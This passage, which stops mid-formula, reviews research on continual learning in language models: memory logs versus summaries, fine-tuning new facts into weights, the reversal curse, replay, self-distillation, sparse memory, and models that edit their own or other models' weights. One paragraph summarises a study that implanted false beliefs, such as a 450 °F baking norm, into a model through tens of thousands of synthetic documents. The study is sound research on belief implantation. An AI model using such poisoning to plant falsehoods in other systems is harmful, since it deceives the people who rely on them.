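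Kumar (2026) argues in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* that an agent's record should be left unaltered for the agent to search. He reports that an agent running database queries over its own event log matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks. Stronger models made better use of the log, and consolidating notes between sessions gave them no further benefit. The article, published in December 2026 on the blog of Hatchery, also proposes a memory design built on raw logs. Hatchery has its own product for developers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

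He blames the information that summaries leave out, and information theory supports part of this. If a summary S depends only on a log L, it can't contain more information about the answer A than the log does:

I(A; S) ≤ I(A; L)

The inequality does not account for the effort of finding the information. A capable model may find everything it needs in a small log, but a weaker model, or one searching a very large log, may do better with a summary that already gathers the relevant facts.

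A November 2026 Anthropic study found an advantage for such summaries. *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that Claude organised company merger documents into a wiki. It then correctly answered 87% of questions that required several sources, compared with 73% when it searched the documents directly. In another test, Claude built a wiki from about 350,000 internal documents (about 420 million tokens) of the software company Stainless, and its score on 25 questions rose from 13% to 48%. Anthropic sells a consolidation feature, so it too has a commercial interest in the result.

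The kinds of questions asked probably explain much of the disagreement between Kumar and Anthropic. If an answer is in one old message, a search can find it with the original wording intact. If it requires connecting several documents, a wiki can store those connections so that later sessions don't have to work them out again. Size also matters, because 420 million tokens is hundreds of times more than most models can fit in context. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench are short enough that keeping everything in context is often practical, which favours using the full history.

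Agents can also learn strategies from experience, and a log of past events may be a clumsy way to store them. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes agents that play a card game using separate stores for rules, summaries of earlier games and strategies for particular situations, instead of a growing log. Adding the strategy store doubled the win rate, but the researchers ran only ten games with each setup, so the doubling may come from a few extra wins.

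Another Anthropic experiment shows that notes and logs also work well together. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that Claude, while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*, recorded that a building was on the eastern side of a mountain when it was on the western side. So each time Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell from the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Between sessions, Claude compared its notes with the word-for-word log, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, it crossed the mountain and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

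## Experiments that write new facts into the weights

The systems in Continual Learning Bench kept their experience as text. The bookshop could instead fine-tune its model on Monday's correction overnight. To find out how well this works, researchers invent facts that a model can't have seen before, train it on them and then ask it about them. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, did this with twenty facts, one after another.

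Most of their experiments used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the model before starting on the next. Each update therefore acted on weights that earlier updates had changed, as it would in a model that kept learning during use.

### Reciting a fact and using it

One of the invented facts is about a metal called Zorvathine, which melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. The researchers tested each fact with five types of question, which they kept out of the training data:

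| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Strictly correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | When does it melt? | Below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn a solid piece into liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a flask made of it hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does it react to cooling, unlike other metals? | It melts |

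The first two types only require stating the fact. The composition question also requires recalling that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C and combining the two facts.

Other language models marked each answer in two ways. Strict marking accepts only the required conclusion. Lenient marking also accepts an answer that states the fact without answering the question. For example, if the model's answer to the question about the flask is only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes lenient marking but fails strict marking. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model can state a fact without being able to use it.

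The gap between lenient and strict scores depended heavily on the training data. In one version, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a small scenario, and contrasts with common knowledge. Right after the model learned a fact, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict scores with repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher with varied examples. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as long did not consistently improve scores on the three harder types of question.

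The varied examples helped mostly because they worded the fact in different ways, although some also spelled out its consequences. When O'Neill and colleagues trained on 24 examples that only restated or recalled the fact, the difference still shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

### Twenty facts in a row

After the model learned the twentieth fact, the researchers tested it on the first nineteen, marking strictly and leaving out the counterfactual questions. It answered 1% of the questions correctly if it had learned every fact from repeated statements, and 46% if it had learned them from varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. The advantage of varied examples therefore looks reliable, but even with them the model got more than half of the questions wrong.

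Distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. In this form of distillation, a teacher copy of the model has the fact in its prompt, and a student copy without the fact in its prompt learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. Strict accuracy on earlier facts was 13% when the student trained on the teacher's answers. It was 27% or 31% when the student trained on its own answers, depending on how the training weighted disagreements between the two copies.

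A further experiment separated the effect of how the model learned an earlier fact from the effect of how it learned the later ones. The researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, using either kind of data at each stage, and repeated this for 24 different first facts. Strict accuracy on the first fact at the end was:

| | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
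| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by an average of

(47.8 + 44.2)/2 − (9.0 + 7.8)/2 = 37.6 points

Using them for the first fact changed it by

(7.8 + 44.2)/2 − (9.0 + 47.8)/2 = −2.4 points

and the 95% interval for this second effect, −9.2 to 4.1, includes zero. Whether a model keeps Monday's correction therefore depends mostly on how someone trains it on the corrections that follow.

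The wrong answers suggest why. O'Neill and colleagues examined a model that had learned twenty facts in sequence from repeated statements. For the facts on which it failed every question after the twentieth, about 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Training on one repeated sentence seems to make the model give that sentence in reply to many questions, including unrelated ones. This would also explain why, across 15 combinations of data and training method, the models with the largest gap between reciting a new fact and using it tended to retain the least after twenty facts.

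The total change to the weights may also matter. Twenty-four steps on one sentence push the weights in much the same direction, whereas steps on varied examples partly cancel out, so the repeated sentence changes the weights more. The researchers didn't control for this, so some of the benefit of varied examples may come from changing the weights less.

In the two-weight model, a new fact did no harm if its input was at right angles to the old one, which suggests another remedy for interference. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that pushed each new adapter to respond to different input directions from the earlier adapters. The adapters hardly overlapped even without the penalty, so it had little to remove. The average overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 0 means at right angles and 1 means identical. Strict accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7%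 with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference over three runs to establish a benefit.

Even varied examples damaged the model's other abilities. After training on twenty facts, its score on 100 unrelated test items, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. A model that loses this much to learn twenty facts isn't learning continually in the full sense. But these were small models, and the researchers didn't mix large amounts of old training text into the new data, which is a common way to limit such damage. The results therefore don't show how well a leading developer could do with a much larger model and more data. The facts were also harder to learn than most of what a model would learn at work, such as a bookshop's refund rule, because most of them contradicted what the model already knew.

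### Traces of forgotten facts

A model that can't answer questions about a fact may still have some record of it. To look for one, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability ℓ that the model gave to a standard sentence stating each fact. The share of the original gain that remained after twenty facts was

(ℓ₂₀ − ℓ₀) / (ℓᵢ − ℓ₀)

where ℓ₀ is the value in the original model, ℓᵢ the value just after the model learned fact i, and ℓ₂₀ the value at the end. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact after twenty writes. The median share that remained in those cases was 69%.

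The 69% is the share of the gain in log-probability that remained, not the share of the probability itself. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a sentence from −40 to −10, and later updates lower it to −19.3, which leaves 69% of the gain. The sentence is then about a billion times more likely than it was in the original model, but about 11,000 times less likely than it was just after training. When asked a question, the model could easily answer with a more recent fact instead.

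The trace is therefore good evidence that later training hadn't fully undone the earlier update, but weaker evidence that the fact could be recovered. Training on later facts might also make any sentence of the same kind more likely, in which case part of the remaining gain wouldn't be specific to that fact. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't recover the forgotten facts from the model.

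### The same fact in the prompt

The researchers also put each fact in the original model's prompt, where a saved note would go. Under lenient marking, the model answered 91% of the questions correctly, compared with 4% without the fact. It could evidently reason about Zorvathine well enough when the prompt included the fact.

Under strict marking, the original model scored 83.3% on the application and composition questions when the new fact was in its prompt. After learning twenty facts from varied examples, the model scored about 46% on the earlier ones from its weights alone. When the researchers put the facts back into the prompt, the updated model scored 77.4%. It had lost some of its general ability, but most of its trouble with the earlier facts came from failing to retrieve them from its weights.

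In the bookshop, this favours the saved note. One sentence in the context would help the model with Tuesday's refund more than a night of this kind of training would, and it wouldn't damage the weights.

### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case of a model that could recite a fact but not use it. The researchers trained GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training text put the description before the name, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description only about 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the training text put the name first, the correct name was no more likely than a random one when the model was given the description. Thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help,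 because they all kept the original order. Yet the models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

Next-token training helps explain the failure. If A comes before B in the text, training raises π_θ(B | A), the probability of B given A. Answering a reversed question depends on π_θ(A | B), which the network computes from a different input, and training doesn't require the two probabilities to be consistent.

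In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same celebrity facts either in context or through fine-tuning. The model reversed the facts almost perfectly when they were in context, but almost never after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had been answers in training, regardless of the question, much as O'Neill's model gave answers from later facts.

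Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the facts in context and write out rewordings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set worked about as well on the reversals as putting the facts in context, and better on some other tests. The additions contained no new information, but the model had done some of the reasoning before training instead of when answering questions.

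Their results also show exceptions to this contrast. When the invented facts formed a rich structure of categories and properties, ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, probably because other facts pointed to the same answers. Some questions about barely described categories stayed hard even with the facts in context. They tested only one model, which is old by current standards, and used mostly nonsense words. But the main difference agrees with what O'Neill and colleagues found in a different family of models.

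### What more varied data can do

Data augmentation, which means adding altered or newly written versions of the training material, has since reduced the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, keeping names intact. This raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on an artificial task. When given the name of a real celebrity's parent, a small model could name the celebrity in only 3.6% of cases, up from 0.9%. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data so that a model with a billion weights could reverse half of its test facts, up from almost none.

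A model that answers in both directions may still have learned two separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words and have the model fill them in. These methods worked on reversals only if the model sometimes had to predict the first-named person or thing; otherwise, accuracy fell to 0%. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were no closer to each other than to those of some unrelated facts. Augmentation may therefore work by teaching the model the reversed fact separately, rather than by giving it a single version of the fact that it can use in both directions.

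Training on varied text about a set of documents can teach a model to answer questions about them as well as it would with the documents in its context. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model invent ways to study a set of Wikipedia articles, such as linking facts together or testing itself, and use them to write training text. A model with 8 billion weights scored 16% on questions about the articles after training on repeated copies of them, and 66% after training on about 4 billion words of the study material, the same score it got with the right articles in its context. But on a finance test that required more reasoning, a model trained this way scored 27%, compared with 44% for a model that had the documents in context.

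In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of generated documents and generated questions and answers. In five of six comparisons, these models did better than models that retrieved passages from the original documents. Larger models needed less material. To match retrieval, a model with 14 billion weights needed about 102 times as much generated text as original text, and one with 1.7 billion needed 813 times as much. Both teams also mixed in ordinary training text, at 10% in their main experiments. Both trained on whole collections at once, so their results show that weights can hold a large body of new knowledge, but not that a model can keep adding to it day after day.

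Models can also learn to use a single new fact widely. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 varied documents that presented a false claim as true, along with 40,000 ordinary web documents. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Models trained this way usually relied on the false claim in indirect tasks. For the cake claim, these included writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. These results are strong evidence that models can do more than recite facts added by fine-tuning. But 40,000 documents is a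 lot of training data for one fact, and the researchers usually taught each model only one.

### Why a model can recite a fact but not reason with it

Part of the explanation is that training changes the weights to suit the training task. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads that Plato taught Aristotle and is trained to answer whom Plato taught. The sentence also says who taught Aristotle, but the training doesn't include that question. If software later puts the sentence back into the context, the model can use it to answer either question. Storing the experience itself therefore lets the model later use information that a weight update may lose.

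Another part is which of the network's layers hold the information. If the model answers at once, it has to find the first fact early enough for later layers to use it in looking up the second. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical and academic facts in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. For example, a model might learn which gene an embryo expresses and which drug targets that gene, then have to name the drug when the question mentions only the embryo. Six models with 1 to 8 billion weights recalled at least 97% of the single facts but answered only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions correctly.

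Dai and colleagues then copied the model's internal representation of the first item from one layer to another while it worked on the question. With the best layers, chosen in hindsight, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%, which is an upper limit on what copying can do. The copying added no new facts, so the models must have already held usable information that their normal processing didn't bring to the right layer. Ordinary fine-tuning tends not to fix the problem because, once the model can recite the facts, the loss is close to zero and the weights barely change.

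A model that can recall a fact can't necessarily build on it either. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) replaced the answers to familiar questions with arbitrary labels, so that the answer for every place in Europe became "crab" and for every place in Asia "zebra". They trained models on some places without explaining the rule, then tested whether the models gave Munich the same label as Paris. Across 70 kinds of fact, recall predicted success less well than how easily a simple linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's internal representation. That measure's correlation with success was 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The facts came from the models' original training, so the result doesn't show how newly added facts would behave, but it gives researchers something better than recall to test for.

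Reasoning can get around some of these obstacles, because once the model writes a stored fact into its chain of thought, that fact is text in its context. For the largest Qwen model that Dai and colleagues tested, a chain of thought raised accuracy on the two-step medical questions from 12% to 39%, but it made the model worse at finding what two facts had in common.

Reasoning can help even with questions that have only one step. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking let models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of facts they hadn't stored. O'Neill and colleagues had turned thinking off, so their models might have recovered some of the forgotten facts with it on. Thinking could also have misled them. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that a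 false fact in the chain of thought makes a false answer more likely, and a model that mixes up its older and newer facts could reason from the wrong one.

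## Training methods meant to add knowledge without forgetting

Replay is the simplest remedy for the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues found. It adds old examples to the training on new material, as when training alternated between facts A and B in the two-weight model.

### Replay and weight penalties

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much replay, which means rehearsing a sample of earlier material during each update, helps a language model that learns several tasks in sequence. Without replay, the model kept 19.3% of what it had learned from the first task after five later updates, compared with 84.8% with replay. Even with replay, the model recalled fewer facts when it learned them in sequence (31.0% of 3,000) than when it trained on all of them at once (61.2%).

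Replay didn't preserve the model's ability to learn new tasks either. In a six-task sequence, a model with 8 billion weights kept at least 92.8% of its original score on every earlier task, but its score on the task it had just learned fell from 0.761 to 0.376 over the sequence. This decline may be partly specific to Liu and colleagues' method, which changes each weight of a compressed model only within its rounding error, so that rounding gives back exactly the file the developer released.

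Replay also requires more training as material accumulates. If every update repeats all earlier material in full, the hundredth update takes about a hundred times as much training as the first.

A weight penalty needs no old examples during the update. It makes changes to a weight more costly the more the old material depends on that weight:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the loss on the new material, θ* the weights before the update, Fᵢ the importance of weight i, and λ the strength of the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known version, takes Fᵢ from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to a change in that weight.

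The two-weight model shows a limitation of the penalty. Both weights matter equally to fact A, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 1, learning fact B moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.5). The answer to A is then 0.75 when it should be 1, and the answer to B is 0.25 when it should be 0. The penalty has only split the error between the two facts, although the weights (0, 1) would get both right. Training doesn't reach those weights because the penalty applies to each weight separately, without accounting for how raising one can make up for lowering the other.

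A table of how every pair of weights interacts would solve this, but it would have 10²² entries for a model with 100 billion weights. Even simpler estimates take a lot of computation and are unreliable for large language models, according to *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

### How far an update moves the answers

A model's weights can change a lot with little effect on its answers, or slightly with a large effect. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the change in the answers. If p and q are two sets of probabilities over the same answers, the divergence of q from p is

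D(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

It is zero when p and q are identical, and large when answers that are likely under p become very unlikely under q.

Suppose a network has to respond to a picture of an even digit with any even digit. For one picture, it starts by answering 4 or 2, which are both right, or 7, which is wrong. Training could raise its accuracy from 50% to 90% in either of these ways:

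| | Answers 4 | Answers 2 | Answers 7 | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After an update that keeps its preference for 4 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| After an update that reverses the preference | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 1.39 |

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used a similar task. A small network was trained on pictures of digits and clothes, then fine-tuned on the digits and tested for how much worse it had become at recognising clothes. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original networks, measured only on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models with 3 billion weights, trained on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, the same measure explained 71%. A developer can therefore estimate the damage during training without the old data.

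Reinforcement learning changed the models' answers less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. At similar scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept their earlier abilities almost intact, while the fine-tuned models lost a good deal, especially after training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. In the digit example, it rewards 4 and 2 equally, but reinforces 4 more because the network already gives that answer more often. Supervised fine-tuning might use a set of answers in which the digit is always 2.

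The same researchers also built supervised answers for the digit task that kept the KL divergence as small as possible. Training a network on these answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from staying close to the original model's answers.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker relationship between forgetting and KL divergence. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. KL divergence looks like a useful warning sign, but it probably doesn't predict forgetting reliably in every setting. Training also can't aim only to keep it small, because a model that learned nothing would have a divergence of zero.

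### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a bookkeeper's correction doesn't come with one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a demonstration, such as a worked example of the right entry. It uses the kind of distillation that O'Neill and colleagues tested, in which a student learns to match a teacher. Here both are the same model, but the student sees only the question x, while the teacher also has the demonstration c in its context.

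In theory, the training reduces

D(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | c, x))

averaged over many questions. (In practice, the researchers got better results with the two distributions swapped, and they used a slowly moving average of the student's weights for the teacher.) The student practises on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher tells it what to change at every token. The teacher also stays fairly close to the original model. On a task that involved choosing the right software tool, its KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

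Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning its performance on each skill dropped soon after training moved to the next.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Some of the test questions were indirect, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year:

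| Training | Every detail right | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|
| On the articles | 9% | 7% |
| On questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

The disaster-test result looks much better than the 27% to 31% that O'Neill and colleagues got when a student trained on its own answers. However, their model had to learn facts in sequence without losing earlier ones, while the disaster-test model learned the whole collection together. The disaster-test model was also larger. Size matters because, in self-distillation, how well a model's weights can learn depends on how well the model, acting as teacher, uses a demonstration in its context. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion.

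Self-distillation can also protect reasoning. When the researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical answers without reasoning steps, its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5% and its chains of thought became shorter. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened the reasoning only slightly.

The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Student models sometimes copy phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher model that was given a text the student doesn't see. The student also still loses some earlier ability, and learning three skills in sequence is a very short test compared with years of work.

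### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Another way to limit interference is to store new facts in weights that little else depends on. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a model in which a table of a million memory slots replaces part of one layer. Each slot has a key and a value. For every token, each of four heads selects the 32 slots whose keys match best, and the model mixes their values.

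Some slots help with almost any text, for example by predicting grammar, so changing them would do widespread damage. To find slots that are specific to the new material, the method borrows a formula that search engines use to find distinctive words:

score(i) = (cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ) · log((N + 1)/(bᵢ + 1))

Here cᵢ is how often the new material uses slot i, N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and bᵢ is how many of those batches use the slot. If N is 1,000, a slot that every ordinary batch uses scores zero, however often the new material uses it, because log(1001/1001) = 0. A slot that accounts for 0.5% of the new material's lookups and is used by nine ordinary batches scores 0.005 × log(1001/10) ≈ 0.023. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main test). The rest stay frozen but still contribute to answers, so a new fact can build on existing knowledge.

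In that test, a model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA, but only 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the model at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods did. Lin and colleagues used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) for the sparse method, which accounts for some of the difference. But the sparse method still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimiser.

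The original method needs a model that already has a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and again finds little forgetting. Full fine-tuning learned less and badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Both papers mostly test factual questions, for which saved notes already work well. It is still unclear whether a few hundred memory slots could hold a skill, such as knowing which suppliers' paperwork to distrust.

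### Models that write their own training notes

Because varied wording strongly affects what a model learns, a model might learn to write better training material for itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do this with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage, writes a list of things that follow from it, and trains a LoRA adapter on the list. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the lists that led to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones.

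A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions before any training, and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on its own notes raised this to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached when trained on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. Each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because scoring it required fine-tuning and testing a model.

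For these scores, the model learned each passage separately, starting from the original weights each time. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the same model repeatedly, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. SEAL rewards a model for learning the current passage but doesn't penalize it for forgetting earlier ones.

SCoL, the successor that Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, adds the missing part of the reward. The model names up to ten of its 28 layers, and only those layers receive an update. In training, each choice earns

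reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

The researchers tested the methods on a stream of 100 passages, with the same kind of training notes throughout:

| Method | Accuracy just after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, one update after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
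| SCoL without the forgetting term | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

SCoL retained far more than SEAL, but after 100 updates the model answered fewer questions about the earlier passages correctly than if it had never trained on them. The updates harmed its ability to answer such questions more than the new knowledge helped. Always updating the last ten layers worked almost as well as SCoL, so most of the improvement in retention seems to come from that simple rule. Letting the model choose which layers to update helped mainly with the newest passage.

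The training also takes a lot of compute. For every passage, Wang and colleagues sampled ten choices of layers, trained a copy of the model for each choice, tested the copies on old and new questions, and kept the best.

### Updates that reset and updates that persist

The methods described so far are meant to leave a lasting change in the weights, but test-time training uses similar updates for a different purpose. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that keeps training on next-token prediction as it reads a long document, compressing the document into some of its weights. Before release, developers train the starting weights so that the model learns well from this kind of reading. The time per token stays constant as the document gets longer, and at 128,000 tokens the model is 2.7 times as fast as one that uses full attention.

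The model returns to the same starting weights for each new document. Forgetting between documents isn't a problem because no updates carry over from one to the next. The weights hold information from the current document temporarily, as a context window would.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on a small selection of easy ARC puzzles. The model chose how to make extra training examples from the demonstrations and how to train on them. Its success rate was 72.5% after it had learned to make these choices, compared with 20% before and 0% with no weight updates. Each puzzle had its own temporary adapter, so solving one didn't help with the next.

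*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, proposes a model whose parts learn at different speeds. It describes an ordinary transformer as having only two extremes: attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of the model's long-term knowledge, don't change at all during use. The proposed model, Hope, has a series of blocks in between. Block i collects gradients and updates its weights once every Cᵢ tokens, with a different Cᵢ for each block. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but also forget sooner. If one block loses some knowledge, another may still hold it and can partly restore it.

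Updating blocks at different speeds resembles the theory of fast and slow memory in brains, but choosing the speeds is hard. If a slow block updates every 100,000 tokens, a 40-token refund rule is only 0.04% of the text used for one update. A fast block would adjust to the rule at once but might lose it by the end of the week. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on learning new languages and answering questions about new documents. For Hope to retain what it learned about a customer, its operator would also have to save the changed blocks after each session and keep them separate from other customers' versions.

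### Models that edit weights directly

Every method above uses gradients. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that GPT-6 Astra could instead improve another model by choosing new values for some of its weights. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which replicated the experiment with Claude, reports that Astra traced the repetition to a pattern of activity in two layers and weakened that pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Qwen's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

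The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, according to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The model evidently already had the mathematical ability, and the edit let it finish its answers. Astra did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely got stuck and whose ordinary mistakes had no single cause.

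The edit is public, so other researchers can test it. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) found that the model finished 105 coding answers with the edit, up from 61 without it. The paper also reports that nine minutes of ordinary gradient training, which changed only 4,096 weights, stopped the loops too. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that one model can diagnose and repair another, but weaker evidence that direct editing is better than training.

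In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights inspect and change those weights with code. The model received its graded answers to practice problems and could run short tests, but had no access to gradients. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, again largely by reducing repetition. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit because the edit didn't help enough. Smaller models from the same family did much worse, and one with 9 billion weights reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

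The edits persist but don't yet accumulate, because each session starts from the original weights and a successful edit replaces the previous one. Fan and colleagues have shown that a model can improve itself from feedback on its mistakes, which is part of continual learning, but not that it can do so repeatedly and keep all the gains.

Teaching a model something new by editing its weights directly is harder than removing a fault. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gave several frontier models 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming capitals or translating words into French, and asked them to edit a small model's weights to add the skill. On one set of examples, Gemini 4 Argon's edits reached 83.9% accuracy and Astra's 75.9%, compared with 85.5% to 87.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

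The edits could also generalise as little as training on one repeated sentence does. When Astra was told that the test would use a single wording, the edited model scored 92.6% with that wording but 4.7% to 19.0% with three others. When the instructions described all four wordings, the edited model averaged 77.9%. In *IWIBench* (2026), another test of direct editing, Astra had to stop a model from using the words "doctor" and "teacher". The model switched to capitalised forms and abbreviations, which Astra blocked or redirected one at a time.

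Adding new parts to a network avoids some of these problems. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), Claude Code built small circuits into a language model, with gates that stay at exactly zero unless the text requires the skill. One circuit added numbers of up to 30 digits perfectly, although Claude had only been able to test it on numbers of up to 12 digits. The gates prevent forgetting on unrelated text, but they also keep the new skill from helping with anything else.

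The models that Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in the article, thinks Astra probably learned the technique from earlier experiments by people.

### Use in released models

The language models trained in these experiments had at most 27 billion weights, and none was a leading company's current product. Cursor, however, updates a released model, Composer, by reinforcement learning, which tends to cause less forgetting. Other companies may well use replay or self-distillation to prepare new versions without announcing it.

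## Controlled comparisons of learning in context and in weights

Most of the experiments on weights compared one training method with another, and Continual Learning Bench compared only ways of storing text. Comparing the two approaches directly requires giving the same model the same tasks and varying only whether its experience is stored as text or used to update its weights. Two studies from 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict. Storing experience as text without changing the model's weights worked badly in one study and very well in the other.

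### Measuring transfer between stages

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, had Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, learn in stages. After each stage they tested it on the questions for every stage, including later ones. Let R_{i,j} be the accuracy on stage j after the model has learned stage i, with i = 0 for the original model. With K stages,

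backward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k})

forward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k=2}^{K} (R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k})

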